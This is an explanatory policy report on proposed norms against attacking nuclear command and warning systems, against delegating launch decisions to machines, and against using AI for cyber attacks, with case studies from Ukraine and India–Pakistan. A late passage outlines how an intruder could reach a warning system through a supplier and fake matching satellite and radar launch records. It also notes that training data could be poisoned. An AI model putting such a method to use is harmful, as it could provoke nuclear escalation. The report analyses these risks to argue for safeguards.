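# Norms against attacking automated nuclear systems and against weaponising AI in cyberspace

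## The three proposed norms and the terms they use

Nine states have nuclear weapons. Each runs a system of sensors, command posts and communication links through which its leaders would learn of an attack and order a reply. Software already does part of the work in these systems, and governments are considering using AI for more of it. AI models have also become useful for breaking into computers. In response, diplomats and researchers have proposed three norms, none of which needs a treaty. The first is that states should not disrupt, corrupt or destroy one another's nuclear command and warning systems. The second is that a person, not a machine, should make any decision to use a nuclear weapon. The third is that states should not turn AI into a weapon for attacking computer systems.

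The non-interference norm already has a fairly standard wording. In *Reducing Cyber Risks to Nuclear Weapons* (2023), the Nuclear Threat Initiative proposed that the United States and Russia "refrain from interference" in nuclear weapons and related systems, including command, control, communications and warning systems.

In this debate, "targeting autonomous nuclear systems" can mean either attacking such systems or opposing their existence. The relevant restraint is non-interference in the first case and human control in the second. Both fall within the subject, but a government may support one without the other. For example, a government that thinks nobody should own an automated launch system may not want to protect one from sabotage.

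### Norms, treaties and promises

A norm is a shared expectation about how states should behave. It may be written or unwritten, and legally binding or not. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, for example, has never entered into force, although 187 countries have signed it and 178 have ratified it. A contributor to the European Leadership Network's *Protecting the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in turbulent times* (2026) nonetheless credits it with a firm norm against testing. India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested nuclear weapons since the treaty opened for signature in 1996, so the contributor must mean that a norm can survive some violations.

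Once a treaty is in force, the states that have ratified it are obliged to one another under international law to carry it out. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, determines which countries may lawfully possess nuclear weapons. A moratorium is a pause in an activity, which a government can usually declare and end on its own. The United States began a moratorium on explosive nuclear tests in 1992, four years before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature.

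A political commitment is a public promise that a state makes without taking on a legal obligation. In a 2022 working paper for an NPT conference, France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to keep human control over all actions critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025), in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, treat that promise as typical of the field. As of March 2025, they found no framework dedicated to AI and nuclear weapons, only passages on human control in broader documents.

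A declared military doctrine is a government's public statement of what its own forces will do. Later in 2022 the Biden administration used much the same words in its Nuclear Posture Review as in the working paper, pledging to keep a human "in the loop", meaning that no such action goes ahead until a person authorises it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes the passage. The review set policy for American forces, whereas the working paper addressed other governments. A later administration could drop either without breaking the law, though only the working paper gives the British and French governments a promise they can cite.

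A confidence-building measure is a step, such as a notification or a hotline, that lets a state show what it is or is not doing. Under the Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation, member states notify one another before they launch a ballistic missile. Crawford (2026), in *The Need for an International Law-Informed Code of Conduct*, proposes a similar code for nuclear command systems. The University of Sydney, in *Global code urged to prevent nuclear launch errors amid AI threats* (2025), presented speed as the advantage of a non-binding code, since it needs neither long negotiation nor ratification. The disadvantage is that a new government inherits no legal duty to follow it.

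Compliance means behaviour that matches a norm, whether or not the norm caused it. States often do what a norm recommends for reasons of their own. In 2016 General Robin Rand, then head of the US Air Force's Global Strike Command, said that he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21 bomber because "I like the man in the loop", especially for a plane with a nuclear mission. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) quotes him as evidence of a wider unease in the Air Force about uncrewed nuclear aircraft. He said this six years before the working paper, so anyone who counted crewed American bombers as a success of the 2022 promise would be crediting it with something the Air Force already wanted.

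Good evidence that the norm works would be a case in which a government was able to break it and wanted to, but held back because of it. Governments seldom publish their reasons, so it is much easier to find evidence that they complied than evidence of why they did.

### From a warning to a launch

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, means the people, sensors, networks and procedures a state uses to order the use of nuclear weapons or hold them back. The American system is the best documented. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, count over 250 components, from satellites to telephone lines, which successive governments added piecemeal over decades. The system's governing requirement, known as "always/never", is that crews must always be able to carry out a president's launch order and no weapon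 may ever go off without one.

In *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) describe China's system as simpler, with little Cold War hardware to retrofit. India and Pakistan place nuclear authority in bodies under their prime ministers and keep command hubs close to the political centre, which raises the concern that a single failure could disable the whole system.

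If an intercontinental missile were launched at the United States, an infrared satellite would detect the heat of its rocket motor within minutes. Radars in places such as Alaska and Greenland would then detect and track it in mid-flight. The American warning system uses both kinds of evidence, a practice called "dual phenomenology". Because the two sources are independent and work on different physical principles, a fault in one type of sensor should not be enough to confirm an attack. In *On the Precipice*, Hays (2026) suggests that the satellite signal alone might still be enough to wake the president.

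After the warning, in Hays's account, officers assess the early data in a threat conference over secure lines. If the evidence of a launch grows stronger, the president, the defense secretary and senior commanders hold a missile attack conference to confirm the details and review the options. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on command and control explains that the president may ask for advice but decides alone, and that his military advisers must then transmit the order. An aide who stays near the president carries the war plans in a briefcase. The president proves his identity with codes from a card and chooses from a set of prepared strikes.

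The Pentagon's command center turns the president's choice into an emergency action message, a short encrypted order. It sends the message by several routes at once, including radio, satellite and aircraft that trail long antennas to reach submerged submarines. Launch crews check the message against sealed codes they already hold, and two people must confirm it and act together. Most American warheads also have an electronic lock that opens only with an authorised code. A missile, unlike a bomber, cannot be recalled after launch.

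According to Hays, this whole sequence must fit within 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack, and within a few minutes for a missile from a nearby submarine. A government faces this deadline only if it intends to fire before the incoming warheads land. It could instead wait for the first detonations, or ride out the entire attack and then decide. The United States deliberately does not say which it would do.

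### Where software can enter

An automated nuclear system is a nuclear warning, decision, launch or delivery system in which software performs a step that a person used to perform. The software does not have to be AI in the current sense. Horowitz and colleagues point out that for decades it consisted of if-then rules that engineers wrote by hand, which work well in predictable settings and badly in new ones. Systems that learn from data have different weaknesses. An adversary can poison the training data or craft an input that a neural network misclassifies with high confidence.

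Early warning has relied on automation almost from the start, because operators could not tell real missiles from radar clutter unaided. The best-known failure came in 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported five American missile launches. Its display flashed "launch" and "missile strike" and gave the alert its highest confidence rating. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, put the odds of a real attack at about even and reported a malfunction. The satellite had measured a flash, but the screen showed an interpretation of it. Horowitz and colleagues conclude that a display showing only the measurement would have made it easier for the operator to doubt the system, though it would have given him one more step to work through.

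Decision support is software that combines reports to show what is happening and what could be done about it. During the Cold War, the KGB developed a program called VRYAN to alert Soviet leaders when the balance of forces called for a pre-emptive strike. Intelligence officers tended to feed it reports that suited their leaders' suspicions, so its output made those suspicions worse. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to be used mainly for warning and decision support, and secondarily for updating target lists during a crisis. A modern decision-support system could combine data from many sensors far faster than people can. But Horowitz and colleagues point out that no data exist on what precedes a real nuclear first strike, so years of good performance in peacetime are weak evidence of how the software would perform when a strike was imminent.

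It is hard to establish how far AI has already been integrated into NC3. Horowitz and colleagues expected cautious bureaucracies to adopt it slowly. By 2025, General Anthony Cotton, the head of US Strategic Command, was calling AI central to NC3 modernisation but insisting that people would keep the final say. Saltini and colleagues infer that integration is very likely under way, partly from agreements between American nuclear agencies and the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic. The stated scope of those agreements is research and model evaluation, which is quite different from using AI in a warning centre.

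At the launch stage, software can transmit a person's order or act without one, and most known examples only transmit it. A person had to start an American system of 1968, but it could then finish transmitting launch orders even if the command centers no longer existed. The Soviet Union's reported Perimeter system automated more of the process, though by most accounts duty officers in a bunker still had to take the last step. Smaller automated functions also matter. For example, Russian missiles reportedly revert to their wartime targets if they lift off without a flight plan, which would turn an accidental launch into an attack on the United States.

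The remaining place for automation is delivery. Ballistic missiles have always steered themselves after launch, but an uncrewed vehicle that patrols with a nuclear weapon aboard would be new. Horowitz and colleagues object that no one would be aboard to take control if its radio link failed or an intruder seized it, and they cite a US stealth drone that came down in Iran in 2011 with its technology intact. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that Vladimir Putin confirmed in 2018, is a less clear case. It would take over a day and a half to reach New York, and a war could end before it arrived, but Horowitz and colleagues found no evidence that it can choose its own target.

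### Second strikes, counterforce and two kinds of intrusion

A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still do unacceptable damage to the attacker. When two rivals both have it, neither gains by striking first. To strike back, a state needs missiles that survive the attack and somebody with authority who also survives, learns what has happened and reaches the crews.

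Counterforce means attacking an opponent's nuclear forces, including the systems that command them. Cutting the links between a leader and his submarines could in principle give an attacker much of the benefit of sinking the submarines. AI may also help an attacker find and track mobile missile launchers. Su and colleagues warn that this would make a state's nuclear forces less survivable and so tempt the state to use them early in a crisis. Horowitz and colleagues are less sure, because a disarming strike requires knowing every launcher's position in real time.

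Cyber espionage copies information from a computer system and leaves the system working, whereas a cyber attack disrupts, corrupts or destroys the system or its data. "Interference" covers attacks but not espionage, and the UN norm on critical infrastructure similarly concerns activity that damages or impairs it. *Cyber red flags*, a paper from the European think tank interface, argues that existing cyber norms can be too ambiguous to guide operations. The line between spying and attack illustrates the problem, because both require the same access to a network. A defender who finds an intruder in a missile-warning computer usually cannot tell whether the intruder came to spy or to attack.

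In the crisis that Hays imagines, intruders spend months mapping the weak points of American nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). This is espionage by definition, but an attacker would prepare in the same way. An AI-enabled cyber operation is one in which an AI model does a substantial part of the work, whether the purpose is to copy information or to damage systems. The wording of a norm against weaponising AI therefore determines whether it forbids AI-assisted spying.

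Intrusion also connects the three norms. A government that fears losing its command system to an attack has a reason to automate, so that it can retaliate without relying on communication links an enemy might cut. Horowitz and colleagues expect the states least sure of their second strike to accept the most risk from automation. But automation speeds up events, leaving people less time to notice that something is wrong. If an intruder has corrupted the sensor data, a danger Cortino and Murphy associate with AI in particular, the error can spread further before anyone corrects it. Each norm therefore makes the others easier to keep. A government that does not expect sabotage, by AI or otherwise, can more safely leave decisions with people. Hays argues that well-designed AI could also give leaders more time to confer by making warning data clearer, though that benefit would depend on nobody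 having tampered with the data.

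## A norm against attacking nuclear command and warning systems

A government that promised to "refrain from interference" in its rivals' nuclear systems would have to decide what the promise covered. It might already have hidden access to a foreign satellite station, or a plan to jam a radar if a conventional war broke out. Four proposals from 2014 to 2026 differ on what such a promise would cover.

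### Four proposals

The earliest of these proposals came from Danzig (2014), in *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, worried about mutually assured destruction, the stalemate between two rivals that could each retaliate after a nuclear attack. According to Nextgov's *Are Cyber Arms Control Agreements Imminent or Impossible?* (2018), he feared that a government that had digitally disabled its opponent's nuclear systems might think it could attack and escape destruction. He wanted the United States, Russia and China to rule out attacks on one another's nuclear command and control. Marks (2014), covering the report for POLITICO Pro, wrote of "cyberattacks". Newspapers can use that word for anything from sabotage to a silent break-in, so it is unclear from the summary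 whether the proposal would also rule out spying.

*China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Levite, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) reports on a four-year project between the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies. It outlines three versions of a pledge not to intrude into "core" NC3. In the first, the two governments would agree on a general description of the core. In the second, each would give the other a list of its own core systems. In the third, neither would list anything, but a government that detected the other inside a core system would say so and expect it to leave. The Chinese participants generally welcomed these ideas, while the American experts largely found them inadvisable or impractical.

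The Nuclear Threat Initiative drew its 2023 proposals from unofficial talks between American and Russian experts, who first met in Moscow in 2019. The experts included a former chief of staff of Russia's Strategic Rocket Force and a former US assistant secretary of defense. Participants did not necessarily endorse every recommendation. Crawford wrote her 15 draft rules alone, using legal analysis. Six restate existing legal obligations, and the other nine recommend good practice. The rules that protect command systems are among those nine, because she finds no rule of international law that specifically prohibits targeting a state's communications systems.

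| Proposal | Protected systems | Forbidden acts | Limits and exceptions | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danzig | Nuclear command and control of the United States, Russia and China | Cyberattacks | Press summaries mention none | Agreement among the three states |
| Levite and colleagues | Core NC3, under one of three ways of identifying it | Any cyber intrusion, including spying | Does not cover physical attack or systems outside the core | Formal commitment between the United States and China |
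| Nuclear Threat Initiative | Nuclear weapons, NC3, warning and delivery systems, their suppliers, and dual-use systems | Attacks, intrusions and digital spying, and helping others to interfere | Covers peacetime and periods of tension; third countries must comply with the NPT | Public political commitments, which one state can make alone |
| Crawford | High command, NC3, and the sensors a state uses to monitor others | Attack, interference, reprisals and countermeasures | States no exceptions; covers armed conflict | Non-binding code for all states, with a monitoring body |

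The proposals differ most over war. The Nuclear Threat Initiative asks for restraint in peacetime and "during periods of increased tension", but its wording does not cover war. Crawford's rules apply during war, when an enemy would have the most reason to attack a command system. International law lets a wronged state respond with a countermeasure, an act that would otherwise be unlawful. Crawford's Rule 12 would bar countermeasures against another state's NC3, even by a state whose own NC3 had been attacked first.

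The American-Russian proposals also differ in that they would protect a third country's nuclear enterprise only if that country complied with the NPT. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, so on a strict reading the pledge would leave out four of the nine nuclear-armed states. A corrupted warning system in India or Pakistan could start a war as easily as one in Russia. The condition is probably meant mainly to preserve the option of sabotaging an illegal weapons programme.

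The Hague Code of Conduct, which Crawford uses as a model, has 144 subscribing states, including the United States, Russia, Britain, France and India. This is good evidence that nuclear-armed states will accept a non-binding code on a sensitive subject. However, China has not subscribed, and subscribing states agree only to provide launch notices and yearly declarations, which is a much smaller concession than giving up a way of attacking an enemy.

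### The argument and the case against it

The reasoning behind the proposals comes down to four premises:

1. A state that doubts its command system may fire early in a crisis, or hand launch authority to junior commanders or machines.
2. Intrusions into the system create that doubt.
3. A shared rule would reduce intrusions.
4. Each side gains more from fewer intrusions than it loses by giving up the option of attacking the other's command system.

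The main opposing view is called damage limitation. If nuclear war comes, a government will want as few warheads as possible to land on its cities. If it could block the enemy's launch orders, it would not have to find every submarine and mobile launcher. On this view, a government that gives up the option of blocking those orders in peacetime accepts more deaths in a war that may happen anyway.

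The first premise applies unless an attack cuts all of a leader's links at once. A supporter of damage limitation would say that a leader whose links are dead cannot fire early, but a leader who is losing them one by one can still send an order and has every reason to send it soon. States also prepare for the loss of their links. Lindsay (2019) points out in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* that a nuclear weapon deters nobody without a network connecting it to political leaders and commanders. Besides automating, a government can give its crews instructions in advance. British missile submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister for use if an attack has destroyed the government at home. Cutting the link to such a submarine would not reliably stop it from firing, and its captain would treat a long silence from London as one sign that the government had been destroyed.

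China may be another example. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) describes a Chinese early-warning system that could let China launch its missiles before an incoming attack destroyed them. This makes China's forces harder to disarm, but it also creates a risk that China will mistake an American missile test for an attack.

Doubt does not always make people hurry, though. An officer who suspects that someone has tampered with his sensors has a good reason to disbelieve an alarm and wait. A state hurries when it doubts that it will still be able to send orders in an hour. The first premise is therefore much more convincing for attacks on communications than for attacks on warning systems, which could make a state either hurry or wait.

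The premise that intrusions create doubt also has a gap, because an intrusion that nobody detects creates none. Undetected intrusions are still dangerous, however. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, consider a crisis in which two nuclear powers test each other's resolve, and conclude that cyber operations against nuclear command undermine deterrence and make war more likely. A cyber weapon works only while it is secret. A government can show off a new missile to persuade its rival to back down, but if it reveals a vulnerability in the rival's command network, the rival will fix it. The attacker therefore enters the crisis believing that it can win, while the defender believes that its deterrent works, so both have reason to stand firm even though one of them is wrong.

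A defender can also have doubts when there is no intruder. James Acton, in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (2020), notes that technical experts broadly agree that perfect network security is impossible. Levite and colleagues add that engineers have modified NC3 systems so often that even people with the necessary clearances struggle to understand them. A norm could remove some of this doubt, but a careful government would still worry about bugs, criminals and states outside the agreement.

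Nextgov reports that researchers at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point see several obstacles to such a rule. It is hard to find out who carried out a cyberattack, so cheating is hard to prove. The technology also changes quickly and depends on skilled people, whom inspectors cannot count as they count uranium. These are serious reasons to doubt that a rule would be self-enforcing, but they matter less for intrusions that a government never really meant to carry out. Levite and colleagues found that the officials responsible for nuclear command and those responsible for cyber operations work in separate, secretive communities with little contact. A hacking team could therefore enter a nuclear network without its own leaders understanding the risk. The Nuclear Threat Initiative proposes that only the officials who can order the use of a nuclear weapon should be able to approve a cyber operation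 that might disrupt another country's deterrent. A government could adopt that rule alone, in secret, and benefit from it even if its rival cheated.

Damage limitation also makes it harder to separate peacetime from war. An attacker usually needs months to get into a well-guarded network and must keep renewing its access as the defender changes the software. A government that wants to be able to disable an enemy's command system by cyber means in wartime therefore has to break in during peacetime. If a state kept a pledge that covered only peacetime and periods of tension, it would also lose much of its wartime cyber option. It could still use bombs, jammers and anti-satellite weapons in wartime, because they don't require such access.

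The crux is whether each side would gain on balance, and a simple calculation shows what the two camps disagree about. Let *p* be the chance that a crisis ends in nuclear war if neither side can attack the other's command system. Suppose that having the option reduces the damage of a war by a fraction *r*, but raises the chance of war by *d*. The option lowers the expected damage only if

(*p* + *d*)(1 − *r*) < *p*, which is the same as *d* < *pr* / (1 − *r*).

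If *p* is 1% and the option would prevent a fifth of the damage, it does more harm than good once it raises the chance of war above 1.25%. If it would prevent half the damage, that threshold is 2%. Nobody can measure these numbers, but *r* is probably small against a large arsenal, because stopping half of several hundred warheads would still leave the attacker's major cities in ruins. Against a state with a few dozen weapons and one fragile command center, *r* could be large. The case for the norm is therefore strongest between the United States and Russia and weakest between the United States and North Korea.

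China falls somewhere between the two. Defense One's *How Cyber Ops Increase the Risk of Accidental Nuclear War* (2021) notes that the United States has never agreed to base its relationship with China on mutual vulnerability, as it did with Russia. Chinese analysts worry that American cyber operations would help to destroy China's deterrent before China could use it, while American officials worry that Chinese operations could cancel out the US advantage in nuclear forces. A norm would ease the Chinese fear by ruling out an option that some Americans see as useful, which may help to explain why the Chinese experts in the Carnegie project liked the pledge and the Americans did not. Supporters of a norm can reply that the American advantage shrinks as China builds more missiles and learns to launch them faster, so an option that looks valuable now may soon prevent little damage and still raise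 the risk of war.

### Entanglement

The norm assumes that an attacker can tell a nuclear command system from an ordinary military one. Often it cannot, because the same satellites, radars or networks are used for both nuclear and conventional missions, a problem known as entanglement. A military satellite might carry orders to both destroyers and nuclear-armed submarines. An enemy that disabled it only to cut off the destroyers would cut off the submarines too.

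The problem is worse because armed forces plan to attack such systems. NSI (2021), in a study of relations between the major powers, finds that American, Russian and Chinese military doctrines all call for strikes on command and control systems in space and on land in a conventional war. Some of those systems also serve nuclear forces, so the defender might mistake a strike meant as conventional for the first move of a nuclear attack.

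Two of the proposals try to address this by changing how states build their systems. Crawford's Rule 9 would give nuclear communications dedicated networks that conventional forces do not use. Her Rule 8 would keep nuclear weapons away from command posts and warning sensors, because an enemy would aim at the weapons first. The Nuclear Threat Initiative recommends separation where possible, including from satellite navigation systems that civilians also rely on, but concedes that separating everything would be expensive.

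Besides its cost, separation has a strategic disadvantage. Entanglement can protect a shared satellite, because an enemy that fears nuclear escalation may hesitate to attack it. A government that moved its nuclear traffic to a separate satellite would make the conventional one safer to attack. It would have good reason to do this only if it believed that others would not attack the nuclear satellite, and a credible norm is one of the few things that could persuade it of that. But the norm would be easier to keep if the satellites were already separate. The two steps depend on each other, which may be why neither has made much progress.

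### The espionage problem

Spies and saboteurs need the same access to a network and get it in the same way. Either would find a way in, obtain an administrator's privileges, install code that survives a restart, and open a hidden channel to the outside. After that, a spy would copy data out, while a saboteur would send in a command to erase or alter something. An intruder who came to spy could also turn to sabotage later by sending new instructions. The Nuclear Threat Initiative gives the example of a data-collection tool that someone finds and mistakes for a time bomb.

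For this reason the American and Russian experts would ban digital spying inside each other's NC3 in peacetime, even though "interference" ordinarily means disruption. They argue that the two countries would lose little, because information from such spying would probably not be decisive. Levite and colleagues disagree. They think intelligence from inside an adversary's NC3 would be highly valuable, especially for early signs of preparations for a nuclear strike, and that states are therefore strongly tempted to collect it.

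Their view seems more plausible. The Nuclear Threat Initiative makes its claim in a footnote without evidence, and it is hard to believe that a president would have no use for information about a rival's launch preparations. Spying can also reassure a government that its rival is not getting ready to fire, which gives it less reason to fire first. But a rival that discovers the spying may be frightened into getting ready, and the spying government may not know that it has been discovered. Governments can also watch for launch preparations without leaving suspicious code behind, for example by photographing bases from space and intercepting radio signals.

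Under the version of the pledge that relies on notification, a government that detects an intruder tells the other government to get out, so it does not have to prove that the intruder meant harm or publish a map of its most sensitive systems. But the message confirms to the intruder that the system matters and shows how good the defender is at detecting break-ins. This approach also depends on identifying the right intruder.

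### What the United States and Russia threaten

Both countries already use nuclear threats to protect their command systems. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the first Trump administration said it might consider using nuclear weapons after a significant non-nuclear strategic attack, such as one on American or allied nuclear forces, "their command and control, or warning and attack assessment capabilities". The Biden administration's 2022 review was less specific. It said the United States "would only consider the use of nuclear weapons in extreme circumstances" to defend its vital interests or those of its allies and partners. It also gave nuclear weapons a role in deterring "a narrow range" of non-nuclear attacks with strategic consequences, which could include attacks on command systems, although the review did not name them.

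Russia is more explicit. The nuclear deterrence policy that Vladimir Putin approved in November 2024 lists the conditions under which Russia might use nuclear weapons. One is an adversary's action against critical state or military sites, if putting them out of service would disrupt a Russian nuclear response. The 2020 version contained much the same condition. The condition does not mention cyber operations, but it does not exclude them, because it depends on the effect on Russia's ability to retaliate. Pure spying would not meet it. Russia's leaders would have to judge whether code that could disable a command post, but had not yet done so, met the condition.

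The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants both countries to stop threatening nuclear retaliation for cyberattacks, but suggests a possible exception for attacks that severely affect nuclear command or warning systems. The exception makes some sense, because such an attack could be the start of a nuclear war and the threat of retaliation might deter it. But it would also keep the nuclear threat in place when the victim's information is worst. A leader whose warning and communications systems were failing would have to use some of those same systems to work out who was responsible.

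### A draft clause and four cases

The elements of the four proposals could go into a single clause:

> In peace and in armed conflict, no state will disrupt, corrupt or destroy a system that another state uses to detect a nuclear attack or to order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. No state will place the means of doing so in such a system.

The clause covers any method of attack, from malware to missiles. It does not prohibit copying information.

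The first case is a piece of code that has lain dormant for a year in a satellite ground station serving both nuclear and conventional forces. A rule that banned only disruption would permit the code until somebody activated it, by which time the rule would be useless. The clause's second sentence is meant to prevent this. But nearly any code that gives an intruder lasting access can also download something destructive, so in practice the sentence would prohibit most spying tools as well. It may also be unclear whether the intruder knew what the station was for. If the owner had put the station on a list of core systems, the breach would be clear. Otherwise the intruder could say, perhaps truthfully, that it was interested only in the conventional traffic. A workable rule would require the intruder to withdraw once it learned of the nuclear role, and would treat staying as the breach.

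Radars are a harder case. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) describes a conventional war in which the United States attacks Russian early-warning radars because they also track objects in space and could help Russia to shoot down American satellites. If the United States only jammed one of these radars for an hour, it would do no permanent damage, but during that hour Russia could not use the radar to confirm or rule out a missile attack from the direction it covers. Of the four proposals, only Crawford's seems to apply, since the others deal with cyber operations and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's also does not extend to war. The draft clause forbids the jamming outright.

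The United States probably would not obey the clause. Obeying would mean losing satellites to protect a Russian radar that was helping to destroy them, and Russia could use the clause to shelter a conventional weapon. Ukraine attacked Russian early-warning radars with drones in 2024, so the temptation to strike them is real. Drafters could withdraw protection from a radar while it was guiding attacks on satellites. That would be fairer, but it would let each side decide in the middle of a war whether the other had forfeited its protection. The clause would probably fail in this case unless both sides had agreed beforehand to keep warning radars out of anti-satellite operations.

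An intruder who enters a command network, copies some files and leaves no lasting code behind would comply with the clause. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's pledge would forbid this, and so would the pledge in the Carnegie project if the network was part of the core. Their stricter rule has a practical advantage in a crisis, because a defender who detects an intruder can establish a breach without having to show what the intruder intended. The best compromise may be to forbid all unauthorised access to a short list of core systems and tolerate spying everywhere else. States would have to agree on the list and would lose some valuable intelligence.

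The last case is false data in an automated warning system. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* rates attacks that exploit trust in data as the most dangerous for escalation. For example, a country's software might combine heat readings from satellites with radar tracks, estimate how likely an attack is, and alert officers when the estimate passes a threshold.

The intruder would probably start with a supplier. The United States and Russia buy components from many companies, and their modernised systems will include widely available commercial technology. The intruder would then use a contractor's maintenance connection to reach the computer that receives the sensor data, and add records of five missile launches that never took place, with believable times, places and temperatures.

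If the false records enter the satellite feed alone, the radars should find nothing when the supposed missiles come within range, which should show that the alarm is false. But an intruder who can write to the database that combines the two feeds can invent matching radar tracks as well. Suppose each type of sensor has a one in 1,000 chance of producing a false alarm in a given period. If the two are independent, the chance that both do so in the same period is one in a million. But if there is also a one in 1,000 chance that an intruder falsifies the combined data, the chance of a false double alarm rises to about one in 1,000. The second sensor then adds almost no protection, although the officers on duty still believe they have two independent confirmations.

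The software works only from the records it receives. If they resemble the attacks in its training data, it will report high confidence, and the screen will show the officers a conclusion rather than a measurement, as Petrov's did. The officers can still catch the error by telephoning a radar station to ask what its own equipment shows, or by asking why anyone would begin a nuclear war with five missiles. Both checks take time, and a government that intends to fire before the warheads land has little. Crawford's Rule 14, which would keep people in the decision chain, helps only if those people can reach evidence that has not passed through the corrupted computer. The Nuclear Threat Initiative suggests a shared source of official launch data against which officers could check a warning. This would help when a real test or space launch looked like an attack, but less when the missiles were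 invented, because a list of announced launches cannot rule out an unannounced one.

Even if the officers identify the alarm as false, the country will know that somebody can make its screens show an attack. It will want to find out who, and it may blame the wrong party. Levite and colleagues recall that the hackers who attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics forged traces of North Korean malware, and that investigators later attributed the operation to Russian actors. The officers may also distrust the next alarm, which could be real.

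By corrupting a warning system, the intruder has clearly breached the draft clause. Few governments would want to do this, since a state gains nothing by convincing a nuclear-armed rival that it is under attack. The culprit is more likely to be a terrorist group, a third country that wants two others to fight, or a military unit that accidentally altered too much data while trying to hide its own conventional missiles. A promise between governments would restrain the military unit if its commanders knew which system they were in. It would do little about the other two unless governments also promised to stop such operations from their own territory, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative recommends.

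An intruder could also poison the software's training data long before any alarm. Those data might sit on a contractor's server that has never been connected to a command post, and the draft clause would not clearly protect that server. To cover it, the clause would have to extend to the data, software and suppliers a warning system depends on, which would give states a much longer list of places to stay out of.

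## Whether states leave nuclear forces and facilities alone

No treaty specifically forbids a state at war from attacking its enemy's nuclear forces. Bombers, missile bases and warning radars are military targets, and the laws of war allow an enemy to attack them if it does not expect excessive harm to civilians. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions and a 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan give some specific protection to power reactors and other civil nuclear facilities. Governments have nonetheless attacked both nuclear forces and civil facilities since 2022, though no nuclear weapon has gone off as a result.

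### Russia's early-warning radars

In late May 2024 Ukrainian drones attacked two Russian radar stations that detect incoming ballistic missiles. At Armavir, east of Crimea, they damaged at least one of two radars. Liang reported in *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* (2024) that satellite images of Orsk, about 1,500 kilometres from Ukrainian-held territory, showed signs of fire around the site but no damage to the radar. The Armavir strike looked like the first of its kind on a site linked to Russia's strategic defence, according to The War Zone's *Strike On Russian Strategic Early Warning Radar Site Is A Big Deal*.

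Ukrainian officials presented the radars as ordinary military targets. One intelligence source told Reuters that the two stations monitored Ukrainian forces in the south, and the source for Bloomberg's *Ukraine Says It Struck Anti-Missile Defense Radar in Russia* (2024) called Armavir a tactical military target. There is a little evidence for this explanation at Armavir and almost none at Orsk. A radar cannot detect a distant missile until the missile climbs above the radar's horizon. Liang cites calculations by James Acton that Armavir could detect Ukrainian ballistic missiles only on their way to a narrow sector that includes Crimea, and drones and aircraft only in unlikely circumstances. Ukraine had begun firing American ballistic missiles at Crimea in April, so damaging the radar might have helped those strikes slightly. Orsk, by contrast, faces Kazakhstan and covers the Middle East and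 western China.

The United States complained to Ukraine, and an American official told the Washington Post that damage to the radars could hurt stability between Washington and Moscow. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, threatened an "asymmetrical response" and accused the United States of irresponsibly failing to prevent the attacks. Russia made no nuclear response, although its published policy already allowed for one if an attack disrupted its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Both radars look south, so damage to one of them left no gap on the Arctic route that American land-based missiles would take. Russian commanders therefore had little reason to see it as preparation for a disarming strike.

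### The bombers and the question of AI guidance

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked Russian strategic bombers with small drones launched from inside Russia. It had spent a year and a half preparing. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft at four bases. Liang (2025), in *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks*, puts the likely losses at seven Tu-95MS bombers, four Tu-22M3 bombers and a cargo plane. An attack on a fifth base failed because the munitions exploded on the way there, according to Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025).

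The Tu-95MS can carry nuclear weapons, but it also launches conventional cruise missiles, and Ukraine says that aircraft from these bases regularly attack its cities. That made the bombers lawful targets regardless of their nuclear role. The pledge that the Nuclear Threat Initiative proposed to the United States and Russia would protect delivery systems only from digital interference. The seven Tu-95MS bombers were about 13% of the 52 that the Federation of American Scientists estimated Russia had in service. Russia's land-based and submarine missiles were unharmed, so it could still retaliate against a nuclear attack.

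OSW (2025), a research centre in Warsaw, described the drones as having an AI-based guidance system, and the head of the SBU, Vasyl Malyuk, listed AI among the operation's components in remarks that RBC-Ukraine published. The SBU said at the time that operators controlled the drones, and that software took over along a planned route when some of them lost their signal. If that is accurate, people probably chose the targets and software helped the drones reach them. But the SBU ran the attack and had an interest in advertising its technology. The operation is good evidence that cheap drones can destroy nuclear-capable bombers, but weak evidence that AI can select them as targets.

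Several days later, Russia replied with a large conventional missile and drone attack on Ukraine. The Russian defence ministry called it a response to "terrorist acts". General David Allvin, then the US Air Force chief of staff, publicly wondered how the United States would cope with an attack like Ukraine's.

### India and Pakistan in May 2025

The fighting between India and Pakistan is a more direct test, because both have nuclear weapons. It began on 7 May 2025, when India struck nine sites it linked to terrorists, two weeks after gunmen had killed 26 people in Indian-held Kashmir. Pakistan probably shot down several Indian aircraft that day. Over the next two nights each side sent drones against the other, and India attacked Pakistani air-defence radars. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) reports that India hit at least 11 military sites, including air bases, on the night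 of 9–10 May.

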